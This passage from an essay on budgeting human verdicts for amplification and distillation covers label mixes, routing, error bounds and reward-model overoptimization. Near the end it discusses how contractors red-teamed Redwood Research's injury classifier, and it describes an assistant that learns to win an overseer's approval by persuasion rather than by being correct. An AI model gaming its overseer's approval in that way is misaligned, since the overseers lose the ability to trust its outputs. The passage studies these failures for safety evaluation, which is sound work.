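The organisation also wants to measure the fidelity of its distilled model, and fast labels may help less with this than with estimating the average verdict. It could buy a fast label for each test question, record whether the model agrees with it, and use a few verdicts to correct the result. Dorner and colleagues show that if the fast labels are no more accurate than the model under test, this method is worth at most a doubling of the number of true labels, however many fast labels there are. The 100 verdicts that the organisation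 considered holding back would then be worth at most 200 verdicts used without fast labels.

Consider a distilled model that matches 90% of verdicts on yes-or-no questions, and fast labels that also match 90%. The possible gain depends on where the fast labels are wrong:

| Questions on which the fast labels are wrong | Squared correlation between the two scores | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only ones the model gets right | 0.44 | 1.8 times |
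| A random tenth, independent of the model's errors | 0.39 | 1.6 times |
| Exactly the ones the model gets wrong | None | No gain |

In the last case, the fast labels are as accurate as in the other two rows, but the model agrees with them on every question, so its score against them is 100% and doesn't show where the model fails. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that a high rate of agreement with the true scores does not guarantee any saving in careful verdicts. The organisation risks shared errors if its fast labels and its distilled model both come from the same pretrained network.

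Uncorrected fast labels can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the fast labels match the verdicts on 75% of the pool. Model A is right on those questions and on another 5% of the pool, and model B is right on everything A gets right and on a further 5%. B is the better model, with a fidelity of 85% against A's 80%. But A agrees with 95% of the fast labels and B with only 90%, because each fast-label mistake that a model avoids counts as a disagreement.

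Dorner and colleagues found similar distortions with real judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly, yet using its answers in place of the key badly scrambled the ranking of a set of stronger models. (These were partly artificial: the researchers had corrected some of Claude Sonnet's mistakes to create them.)

They also calculated the largest gain that correction could bring on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies. With yes-or-no scores, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and on MMLU it was often well below two. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its single best answer raised the gain somewhat. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, the gain slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger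 Claude 3.5.

The limit loosens when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the largest possible gain rises from twofold to fourfold. This might apply early in a project, when the distilled model is still worse than a hurried person. Sampling test questions unevenly can also exceed the limit in principle, but Dorner and colleagues found that dividing questions into groups rarely brought more than a twofold gain for leading models.

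The limit is also consistent with the gain of 2.44 for the average verdict. The fast labels only have to predict H's answers to help estimate that average, but to help measure fidelity they have to predict where the distilled model will disagree with H. A model trained on verdicts may already have learned everything the fast labels could add.

### The questions that needed amplification

People use the amplified process because quick answers are unreliable on some questions. Quick and amplified labels may therefore correlate least on those questions, even if their average correlation over the pool is high.

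Suppose fast labels match 94% of verdicts on the nine-tenths of the pool where the answer is fairly obvious, but only 50% on the rest, which is no better than chance. Overall they match almost 90%, which gives a correlation of about 0.8 if half the verdicts and half the fast labels are "yes". The organisation would buy 469 verdicts and 12,500 fast labels, and its estimate for the whole pool would be very accurate.

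Only about 47 of those verdicts would concern the difficult tenth. The standard error for the average verdict there would be 7.3 points, slightly worse than the 7.1 points from 500 random verdicts and no fast labels. If the organisation also used the λ that suits the whole pool, the useless fast labels would add noise and raise the standard error to 9.3 points.

Consistent errors in fast labels are easier to correct. If hurried people always underestimated the delay from tunnels by two years, a few verdicts would be enough to correct all their estimates. But if H's answer depends on a soil report that nobody reads in half a minute, the fast label doesn't reflect the report, and the correction has to come entirely from verdicts.

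A high correlation can be misleading too. If the fast labels come from the same AI model that assists H, an error in that model may appear in both the fast labels and H's verdicts. The correction uses only the differences between the two, so a shared error would remain in the estimate, however precise the estimate was.

The organisation should therefore estimate ρ separately for questions where it expects careful work to change the answer. A pilot that collects both labels for 50 such questions would cost $20,050. If the true correlation were 0.5, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.1, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful fast label from a nearly worthless one. The organisation could reuse the careful verdicts later, so most of the money would not be wasted.

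## Should the money buy more questions, better verdicts or repeated ones?

If the distilled model trains on fast labels as well as verdicts, the organisation has to divide its money between many cheap labels and a few careful verdicts. It could also put more work into each verdict, or buy a second verdict on a question that already has one.

### Cheap labels first, careful ones second

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how the best mix of weak and good labels changes with the budget. They used yes-or-no versions of standard language tests on subjects such as science and social situations. The good labels were the correct answers, and the weak labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and cost a tenth as much. Prices were in fictitious dollars, where $1 buys one good label regardless of its real cost.

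They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on weak labels first and then on good labels for different questions. Averaged over five tests, buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64. A mixture worked best at around $256 to $512, and buying only good labels worked best from $1,024 up.

A $64 budget bought at most 640 weak labels, and the model could still learn from more, so the next dollar was best spent on ten more weak labels. With a few hundred dollars, additional weak labels helped little, but good labels could correct some of the remaining errors. With $1,024, the model could learn nearly everything it needed from good labels alone.

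The next table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three of the tests.

| Budget | Weak labels, then good ones | Same, with two examples in the prompt | Same as the first, with good labels chosen by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, about 90% of the labels in the best mixture were weak. That is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, so each kind took about half the money.

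For the last column, Mallen and Belrose bought good labels for the questions the model was least certain about after the first stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 and made no difference at larger budgets. Repeated runs varied by one or two points, so even the two-point gain is small. Putting two weakly labelled examples in the prompt helped more at $65 and cost almost nothing.

Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, 256 or 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% after ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence that the range of budgets where mixing helps shifts lower as models grow. GPT-4o-mini's earlier training may also have given it an advantage.

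The organisation's $200,000 would buy 500 verdicts, which would put it in the range where a mixture did best. Its fast labels are 400 times cheaper than its verdicts, not ten times, so trying a mixture costs little. Giving up 12 verdicts, or 2.4% of the total, would pay for 4,800 fast labels, though a large current model might not need them.

### A weak teacher with an expensive education

The small model that produced the weak labels was trained on 8,000 correct answers. At $1 each, those answers would have cost almost twice the largest budget in the table, but Mallen and Belrose did not count them. For the organisation, 8,000 verdicts would cost $3.2 million, so its fast labels would have to come from hurried people or from a model trained on few or no verdicts. Those labels might be wrong in different ways from the small model's.

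A model trained on weak labels can be more accurate than the labels themselves. Burns and colleagues studied this effect, *weak-to-strong generalization*, in 2023. They fine-tuned strong pretrained models on labels that were often less than 90% accurate, and found that the models tended towards correct answers that pretraining had already partly taught them. A common measure of success is how much of the accuracy gap between the weak labels and a model trained on good labels the new model closes. Suppose fast labels match 75% of verdicts, and a model trained on plenty of verdicts would match 85%. A model trained only on fast labels would close half the gap if it matched 80%.

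This works best when the errors follow no pattern the strong model can learn. If hurried people misjudge bus lines at random, the model cannot predict their mistakes and may learn the sensible rule underneath. But if they always underestimate tunnel delays, it can learn that error just as easily. The method also relies on the model already having some ability to find the right answer, so it would help least with H's surprises.

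Several weak labellers can do better than one. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small models, each focusing on the parts of answers that earlier models got wrong. The models then voted on harder questions, with the more accurate models' votes counting for more, and a larger model trained on the result. On questions like those in training, the combined small models improved by up to 4% and the larger model by up to 3.2%. The organisation could copy the idea by buying fast labels from three different sources for $3 a question, though voting would remove only the errors that the sources did not share.

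### When a mixture is worse than one kind of label

Later work gives less reason to mix human and AI-generated data. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of preference data at equal cost. Each human comparison cost an estimated $1.30. Each synthetic comparison cost one or two cents, with one AI model writing two replies and another choosing between them by a majority of 32 votes.

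Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. On a test of helpfulness, human data became competitive only at $13,000, and it overtook the best synthetic result for two of three models. Human data never caught up on summarisation. An AI judge scored the results, but it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

Banerjee and colleagues then spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. On average, no mixture beat the better source alone. On summarisation, Llama-3.1-8B beat a reference summary in 52% to 56% of comparisons using the mixtures, 59% using human data alone and 72% using synthetic data alone.

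Training order may explain part of the difference from Mallen and Belrose. They trained on the good labels last, so those labels could override the weak ones, whereas Banerjee and colleagues combined both sources in a single training run. Even with 99% of the money spent on human data, that run contained about 1.3 synthetic helpfulness pairs for every human one. The human data was also not clearly better than the synthetic data. One human source, which inferred preferences from Reddit scores, made all three models worse than before training.

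Training on a small set of human labels alone can also make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of summary comparisons before training and only 20% after training on 230 human examples. It needed about 6,000 examples to recover. Training on 500 verdicts could also make the organisation's model worse, so the organisation should compare the trained model with the original on held-out verdicts.

*Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (2026) supports buying cheap data first. Its models learned to mark the words that show where one Latin text reuses another. After training on synthetic examples, further training on 200 pairs selected by uncertainty gave a score of 84.6, compared with 83.5 for random pairs and 84.4 for all the annotated pairs. Without the synthetic examples, random selection beat uncertainty selection, the same slow start seen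 in earlier experiments. A few thousand fast labels might let the organisation start choosing questions sooner.

Adding more comparisons does not always improve a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a model built from fewer than 500,000 human-verified comparisons and tens of millions that AI models curated automatically. In a test with an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, while adding curated ones kept helping. The human-verified comparisons cost between $0.10 and $0.70 each, so together they cost at most about $350,000, the price of 875 of the organisation's verdicts.

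### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

These experiments used answer keys or quick preferences as the good labels. Evans and colleagues instead tried to predict what people would say after thinking for longer. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people answered questions that called for a rough estimate, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the other, they judged whether politicians' statements were true, and were allowed to search the web.

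Each person gave a probability at three points in time. For the estimates, people first answered within 15 seconds, then could revise their answer during the next minute and again during a further three minutes. For the political statements, the stages lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

Evans and colleagues hid most of the slow answers from the learning algorithms to imitate a dataset of mostly fast ones. One of the two best algorithms, a hierarchical regression, pooled everyone's answers to a question and modeled how they changed with time. The table shows its average squared error in predicting a person's slow answer.

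| Slow answers available for training | Rough estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| 10% | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| 3% | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Always guessing 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |

When trained on 3% of the slow answers, the regression kept 60% of its advantage over guessing on the estimates. This may be promising for a label budget, but it is unclear how much the fast answers contributed, because the comparison does not include an algorithm trained on the same slow answers without the fast ones. The regression also did not use the wording of the questions, so it could not make useful predictions about a question that nobody had answered.

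An algorithm that was given the correct answers still predicted people's estimates poorly when it assumed everyone would give those answers with full confidence. Its error was 0.216, much worse than guessing 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong. The error fell to 0.111 when it instead predicted people's average confidence in true statements and in false ones.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test and gave three reasons:

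- Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than expected. A better task would need more research and reward each extra bit of work.
- Differences between people were hard to separate from noise. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer on each task, and a single probability reveals little about how someone thinks.
- Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn which kinds of question people find hard.

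Current language models might ease the third problem, because they can use the text of a question and relevant background knowledge. Ought has published the data and code, so repeating the test would need no new human judgments. The first problem would remain, because four minutes of thought without outside help is very different from five hours with AI assistants, and a method could do well on this dataset without having to predict a real discovery.

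### Sending only some questions to people

Another way to divide the work is *routing*, in which an AI model labels most questions and people label the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a router for comparisons between two AI-written texts:

1. A general language model labels every pair with the text it thinks people would prefer.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and learns to score texts.
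3. For each pair, the system subtracts the rejected text's score from the chosen text's score and ranks the pairs by this gap.
4. People label pairs with small or negative gaps. The system reverses the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone.
5. The reward model retrains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more influence, and on the AI labels with the largest gaps. The process then returns to step 3.

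For example, suppose the AI label prefers transit plan A to plan B. If the reward model gives A 2.1 and B 0.3, the gap is 1.8 and the label stays. If the scores are 1.1 and 1.0, the gap is only 0.1 and the pair goes to a person. If they are 0.2 and 2.1, the gap is −1.9 and the system may switch the label to B.

The router needs no separate training set of mistakes. It relies on most of the AI labels being right, so that a wrong one conflicts with the pattern in the others. When people labelled 6% of a dataset of chatbot replies, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the AI labeller, GPT-4o. When they labelled 7% of a dataset of Reddit summaries, it reached 88.0%, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o.

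Xu and colleagues also trained chatbots on the resulting labels. An AI judge compared each chatbot with a version without preference training, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained chatbot won.

| Labels used for training | Chatbot replies | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI labels plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI labels plus human labels on routed pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
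| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Besides choosing the pairs, Xu and colleagues repeated the human labels and left out doubtful AI labels. When they dropped both steps, accuracy on the chatbot data after five passes was 75.8% instead of 87.7%. A few corrections had little effect while thousands of uncorrected labels remained in the training data.

The human labels may have been unusually easy to predict. Banerjee and colleagues mention that the chatbot dataset's creators reported 63% agreement between people on its helpfulness comparisons. The noise-ceiling calculation used earlier implies that no model could match labels that inconsistent more than about 76% of the time. The labels behind the 89.6% were probably much more consistent, and the saving could be smaller with people who change their minds.

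The organisation also has far fewer verdicts to route. It can buy only 250 if it also buys fast labels for the whole pool. If 10% of the fast labels were wrong, a perfect router could correct 250 of the 10,000 errors and raise agreement from 90% to 90.25%. Any larger gain would have to come from the model applying those corrections to similar questions. Labelling 6% of the pool by hand, as in the chatbot experiment, would cost $2.4 million.

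*ACT as Human* (2025) gives a rule for budgeting human review when an AI critic checks AI-written labels and passes the suspicious ones to people. With a perfect critic, the number of reviews would equal the number of wrong labels. Because the critic misses some, the paper recommends a buffer. An extra 10% nearly closed the remaining gap in the trained models' performance on four of six datasets. For a pool with 10,000 wrong labels, the reviews would cost $4 million before adding the buffer.

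A router can also send the wrong questions to people. If all but one of the fast labels about tunnels are wrong in the same way, the reward model will learn the mistake as a strong pattern and give those wrong labels large gaps. It might even reverse the one that was right. Xu and colleagues check for broad misunderstandings by showing people a small sample of the pairs with the largest gaps, less than 0.1% of the data. With 12,500 fast labels, 0.1% would be about 12 questions. If H agreed with all 12, the error rate among the confident labels could still be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. The organisation would need to set aside more than 12 verdicts for random checks.

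### A second opinion or a new question

The organisation could also buy several verdicts on each question. If each verdict independently has a 90% chance of matching the majority verdict, the majority of three matches it 97.2% of the time. But the same money then covers 166 questions instead of 500.

We can compare the two by counting the bits of information that the labels provide about majority verdicts. Preparing a new question costs money, for example to collect the documents for a transit proposal. The last column below gives the preparation cost above which three verdicts per question provide more information for the money.

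| Chance that a verdict matches the majority | One verdict on each of 500 questions | Best of three on 166 questions | Preparation cost at which three become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 bits | 11 bits | $260 |
| 75% | 94 bits | 62 bits | $410 |
| 90% | 266 bits | 135 bits | $1,090 |

If new questions are free, spreading the verdicts over more questions is better in every row, though the advantage is smallest when H is inconsistent. This fits the findings of Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008). *Get Another Label?* studied when to buy repeated labels from unreliable workers, and reports that even labelling everything several times can bring a considerable advantage once unlabelled examples cost something to process. The organisation already has its 100,000 questions, so a general policy of repeating verdicts would probably waste money.

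Other evidence also favours new questions. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted how panels of people would label emotions in conversations. On three datasets, a second extra vote on the same item improved the predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget over more items did better at all 15 budgets and settings tested, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of them.

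*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found a similar pattern for search engines. With a fixed number of labels, marking one relevant passage for each of many searches gave better top results than marking up to four for each of fewer searches. The extra labels were for different passages, so they were not strictly second opinions.

Sheng and colleagues found that repeating labels on carefully chosen examples was generally better than repeating them on every example. To see why, suppose the model correctly predicts the majority verdict on 95% of a group of routine questions. It predicts "yes" on one of them, but H says "no". Either H has slipped, with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, or the majority verdict is "no", with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The chance of a slip is therefore 0.095/0.14, or 68%.

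A second verdict on that question, after the surprising first one, would provide about 0.47 bits. That is about four times the 0.12 bits from a first verdict on another routine question, but slightly less than the 0.53 bits from a first verdict on a question where the model predicted 50%.

Of 300 routine questions, about 42 would produce a surprising verdict, and checking all 42 would cost $16,800. About 13 of those surprises would be real. They might be the most valuable verdicts in the set, because they reveal where the model's confident predictions are wrong. Throwing out surprising verdicts without a second opinion would remove these along with the mistakes.

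It also matters who gives the second opinion. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that going back to the same person, with a good rule for choosing which labels to re-check, can reduce errors about as well as hiring several people of different ability. That holds if each check is an independent chance to catch the error. If H trusted a wrong cost estimate from the assistant the first time, H will probably trust it again, so a different person with a different assistant would be a better check.

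### Ten short judgments or one long one

A five-hour verdict costs $400, as much as ten half-hour judgments at $40 each. In amplification, H would have time for fewer subquestions in a half-hour judgment, or would have to accept the assistant's answers without splitting the subquestions further.

Suppose a half-hour judgment matches the majority five-hour verdict 70% of the time, and a single five-hour verdict matches it 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of nine short judgments on one question also matches 90% of the time, and costs $360 instead of $400. Ten short judgments on ten different questions would be better still for training, because they would carry about 1.2 bits in total, compared with 0.5 for one long verdict. By this count, short judgments on different questions are the better purchase whenever they match more than about 64% of the time.

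The calculation fails on questions like the earlier one that depended on a soil report, because everyone who stops after half an hour may be misled by the same optimistic summary. If only 20% of short judgments matched the careful verdict on such questions, the majority of nine would match it just 2% of the time. Averaging would make the wrong answer look almost certain, and a model trained on the averaged labels would learn the mistake because the labels would be so consistent.

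H could also give a cheaper kind of judgment by comparing two AI-written answers instead of working out a full one. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) developed a method that learns how to divide a budget between true labels and such comparisons. They prove that their estimates are as precise as possible when the samples are very large, but this gives little assurance about a sample of 500 verdicts.

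Paying people to spend more time on a verdict does not guarantee that they will think harder about it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) starts from the concern that people may rely on an AI assistant instead of making an effort themselves, so the quality of a label depends on how much effort the payment encourages. In the scheme it analyses, the assistant deliberately gives a wrong answer on some tasks, and people earn a bonus for getting those tasks right. If 25 of the organisation's 500 verdicts were checks like this, they would cost $10,000 before bonuses. Catching 20 of the 25 errors would suggest a detection rate of 80%, give or take 8 points. The planted errors would have to resemble the assistant's real ones, or H could learn to spot only the planted ones.

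The timed answers from Evans and colleagues are the closest evidence on how much time per verdict is worth paying for, and they suggest a simple way to get better evidence. H could write down a provisional answer after half an hour, after two hours and at the end. This would add almost nothing to the cost of a verdict and show how often the later hours change the answer.

Suppose H's answer after two hours matched the five-hour answer on 48 of the first 50 questions. If cost is proportional to time, a two-hour verdict costs $160, and the remaining $180,000 would buy 1,125 of them instead of 450 five-hour verdicts. With only 50 questions, the true rate of later changes could still be as high as 14%. The two questions on which H changed the answer would matter more than the rate. If both involved tunnels, the organisation could keep the full five hours for tunnel questions and shorten the rest.

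## What can a small set of verdicts not show about the distilled model?

A model can learn the right answers from a few verdicts, but confirming that it has may take thousands more. In the earlier example of bus lines sorted by riders per dollar, 17 verdicts costing $6,800 were enough to find the exact point where H's answers switch from "no" to "yes". But that search assumed the answers switch only once. If H would also reject a few lines further up the list because they cross a flood zone, the 17 verdicts would probably miss them. Ruling out such exceptions requires testing the model on random questions.

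### What 100 clean tests can rule out

Suppose the model disagrees with H on a fraction p of the pool. The chance that n random tests turn up no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

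| Random tests, all clean | Cost | Error rate could still be | Errors in 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40,000 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | $1.2 million | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | $12 million | 0.01% | 10 |

A claim of fewer than 1 error in 10,000 would need about 30,000 tests to support it, even if the model passed them all. A single error would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6 in 10,000. The limits are also weaker for parts of the pool. If 10 of the 100 clean tests concerned tunnels, the error rate on tunnel questions could still be as high as 26%.

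In practice, 100 tests would almost always produce some disagreements. If each verdict has a 10% chance of differing from the majority verdict, even a perfect model will disagree with about 10 of them. The rule is therefore more useful for serious failures that H would recognise every time, such as recommending a design with no emergency exits.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) shows that even a very large random test may reveal little. The team, at Redwood Research, trained classifiers to detect story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Contractors labelled 100,033 random passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The best classifiers missed two of these and the worst missed three, so the test could not show which were more reliable. At $400 a label, the test would have cost about $40 million.

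Testing doubtful questions more often, and weighting the results to correct for it, can reduce the number of verdicts needed to measure an ordinary error rate. It does little to reveal rare failures on questions that nobody thought were doubtful.

### Wrong subanswers

An error rate of 3% may be acceptable in a finished answer but not in an assistant's subanswers. If H needs five subanswers and each has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, all five are right 0.97⁵, or 86%, of the time. To make all five right 97% of the time, the assistant would need an error rate of about 0.6%. Supporting that figure would take 500 tests without an error, which is the organisation's whole budget.

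Errors may not be independent. If the assistant's errors all fall on the same few questions, so that it gets all five subanswers wrong together, all five could be right up to 97% of the time. But wrong subanswers that agree with each other are harder for H to notice.

Christiano and colleagues tracked how accuracy changed with depth in their shuffling task, which involved up to 63 repeats. H could work out two or three repeats without X, and the amplified process quickly learned to get these right. At each greater depth, the process was slightly less accurate than X was one level below, because it needed several of X's answers to be right. X then lost some more accuracy in copying the process.

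A simple model shows how small these losses have to be. Suppose X miscopies a fraction ℓ of answers at every level, and each answer depends on two answers from the level below. After five levels, an answer rests on 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 answers, so X is right (1 − ℓ)³¹ of the time. That is 97% if ℓ is 0.1%, but 73% if ℓ is 1%. A test with 100 verdicts could not distinguish these two values of ℓ.

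H can stop some errors from spreading when an answer is easier to check than to produce. In the shortest-path task, H asks X for the next point on the route, then looks up whether that point is connected to the start. If it is not, H returns a question mark instead of a wrong distance.

H can sometimes repair the error too. When asked which point comes next, H gets two candidates and discards any not connected to the start. If both are connected, H asks X how far away they are and chooses the closer one. But a connected point in the wrong direction passes the first check, and the second check relies on X again.

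If H caught and corrected 80% of the wrong subanswers, the error rate would fall from 3% to 0.6%, and all five subanswers would be right 97% of the time. In the transit comparison, H could easily catch a tunnel estimate larger than the whole project's budget. H would probably miss a plausible estimate that was 30% too low, especially if every copy of the assistant gave the same figure.

### Why each round needs new verdicts

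A clean test result applies only to the model and the kinds of question tested. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of Christiano's method, points out that each new model takes on new tasks and has more ways to carry them out. Good behaviour on the previous round's tasks therefore does not show how the model will behave on the next round's.

Research on imitation learning, in which a model copies an expert's actions, gives a mathematical reason to collect new examples. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that small mistakes can compound over a series of steps. Suppose a model learns to drive from a person's example and makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps in situations the person encountered. Its first mistake may put the car in a position the person was never in, and the model may then get every later step wrong.

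Over 100 steps, the model has about a 10% chance of making a first mistake, which on average comes halfway through. It could therefore average about five mistakes per trip, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to others. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps.

A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting the model drive while the expert labels the situations it gets into. The model then retrains on all the examples collected so far. If the expert can recover from a mistake with limited further loss, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

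In amplification, X's answers influence what H asks next, so a new X can lead H to subquestions that no earlier verdict covered. Old verdicts can also go out of date. Christiano and colleagues trained on each generated answer about ten times and then discarded it, which they could do because a computer produced the answers. An organisation that paid $400 for each answer would want to keep them.

The organisation could check whether its old verdicts are still usable by having H judge 20 of the questions again, for $8,000. In the noise-ceiling example, two runs of the same process agreed 82% of the time, so if nothing has changed, about 16 of the 20 should match, and the chance of 13 or fewer matches is only about 5%. A result that low would suggest that the new assistant had changed H's verdicts.

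Testing every round also leaves few verdicts for each round's test. If the organisation kept 17 of the 83 verdicts in each of six rounds for testing and the model got every one right, its error rate could still be as high as 16%.

### When the distilled model becomes a reward

The organisation might use a distilled model to rate answers and train another model to earn high ratings. Rare mistakes then matter much more. Suppose the rating model judges 97% of possible answers correctly and badly overrates the rest. If the other model writes 100 answers and the rating model picks the one it rates highest, there is a 95% chance that at least one is overrated, and an overrated answer may well be picked. The rating model would still score about 97% on a test of random answers.

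Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because asking people would have been too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label comparisons for training smaller reward models. They then used the smaller models to select better answers or train for them. As they optimised harder, the true score (the larger model's rating) rose and then fell.

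When they selected the best of n answers, the true gain followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. For the best of n answers, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly errors in the reward model reduce the gain. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with β log d in place of βd.

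Random errors in the ratings do not explain the fall. If true quality and error are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, an answer rated 2 points above average has an expected true quality 1 point above average. Choosing higher-rated answers would still improve quality, but only half as much as the ratings suggest.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from patterns that stop holding outside the training data. For example, if longer answers are better in every training comparison, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

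More data raised the peak and reduced the later decline. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training four times on the same data didn't. The 2,000 figure comes from models of the GPT-3 generation, and Tao and colleagues later got useful rewards from 100 to 1,000 pairs by starting with a stronger language model.

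Fresh labels should help too. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the optimisation into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add βd ln k to the final score. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round. That might not hold under a fixed budget, because each round's reward model would have fewer recent verdicts to learn from.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in true quality, as measured by GPT-4's judgments, in methods that train directly on comparisons. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted those results well.

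*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a clearer account of how the number of comparisons matters. In its mathematical model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't help anyone choose among the rest. If K is the KL divergence and p the fraction of answers relevant to a given question, the average gain is at most

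σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

If every answer is relevant, 500 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.7σ. With 500,000 comparisons, the limit is 5.3σ. If only a tenth of the answers are relevant, the limit for 500 comparisons stops rising at a divergence of about 4.6, roughly that of choosing the best of 270 answers. Optimising harder would raise the reward model's ratings but not the limit on real improvement.

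In the experiments, the best true score grew roughly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A formula using ln M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

The researchers found each peak by checking the true score, which came from a 70-billion-parameter model. The organisation would instead need fresh verdicts on its optimised model's answers to find its own peak. Twenty verdicts, costing $8,000, would measure the average true rating to within about 0.4 standard deviations. Training should stop if the predicted rating keeps rising between checks while the true rating stays flat.

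H can be exploited in a similar way. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes a case in which H asks several copies of the assistant for a plan and accepts the first plan that looks good. Distillation would then favour whatever wins H's approval fastest. After a few rounds, the assistant could be very good at persuading H, and verdicts from the same H would not reveal the problem.

### Paying people to find failures

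If random tests rarely find failures, the organisation could pay people to look for them and then train the model on what they find. This approach, called *adversarial training*, can be far cheaper than random testing. If the model fails 1 time in 10,000, random testing would need 10,000 verdicts on average to find one failure, which would cost $4 million. Suppose a person paid $80 an hour takes 26 minutes to find a suspicious case, and H confirms one in five as a real failure. Each confirmed failure would then cost about $2,200, including the five verdicts.

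Ziegler and colleagues tried this with their injury classifier. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier rated as safe. A tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's rating and suggested replacements. After the classifier was trained on these and earlier adversarial examples, contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes to find another failure, up from 13. Without the tool, they needed 44 minutes, up from 20.

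The extra time the contractors needed shows that the classifier had become harder to fool in the ways they tried. It is not evidence of how often the classifier would fail in use, because nobody knows how likely the contractors were to find any particular failure. On the random test, adversarial training made no measurable difference.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* called the tone of its original announcement too positive. A researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly, and the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%. Redwood Research suspects that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples.

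The contractors often repeated the same simple tricks, and most of their examples were borderline cases. Redwood Research retrained the classifier only once while the contractors were using the final version of the tool. It now thinks frequent retraining would have made the old tricks useless and forced them to find new ones. It also recommends rewarding contractors for finding the worst failures.

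If the organisation retrained more often, each round would have only 83 verdicts to cover adversarial examples as well as ordinary training and testing. The method also depends on H recognising a failure when shown one.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* argues against fixing failures until nobody can find more, because the remaining failures may be ones nobody thought of. The organisation can still use adversarial search to improve its model, but it should reserve some verdicts on randomly chosen queries for measuring the result. It should treat a long search that finds no failures as evidence only about the kinds of failure people looked for.

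### When single mistakes are cheap

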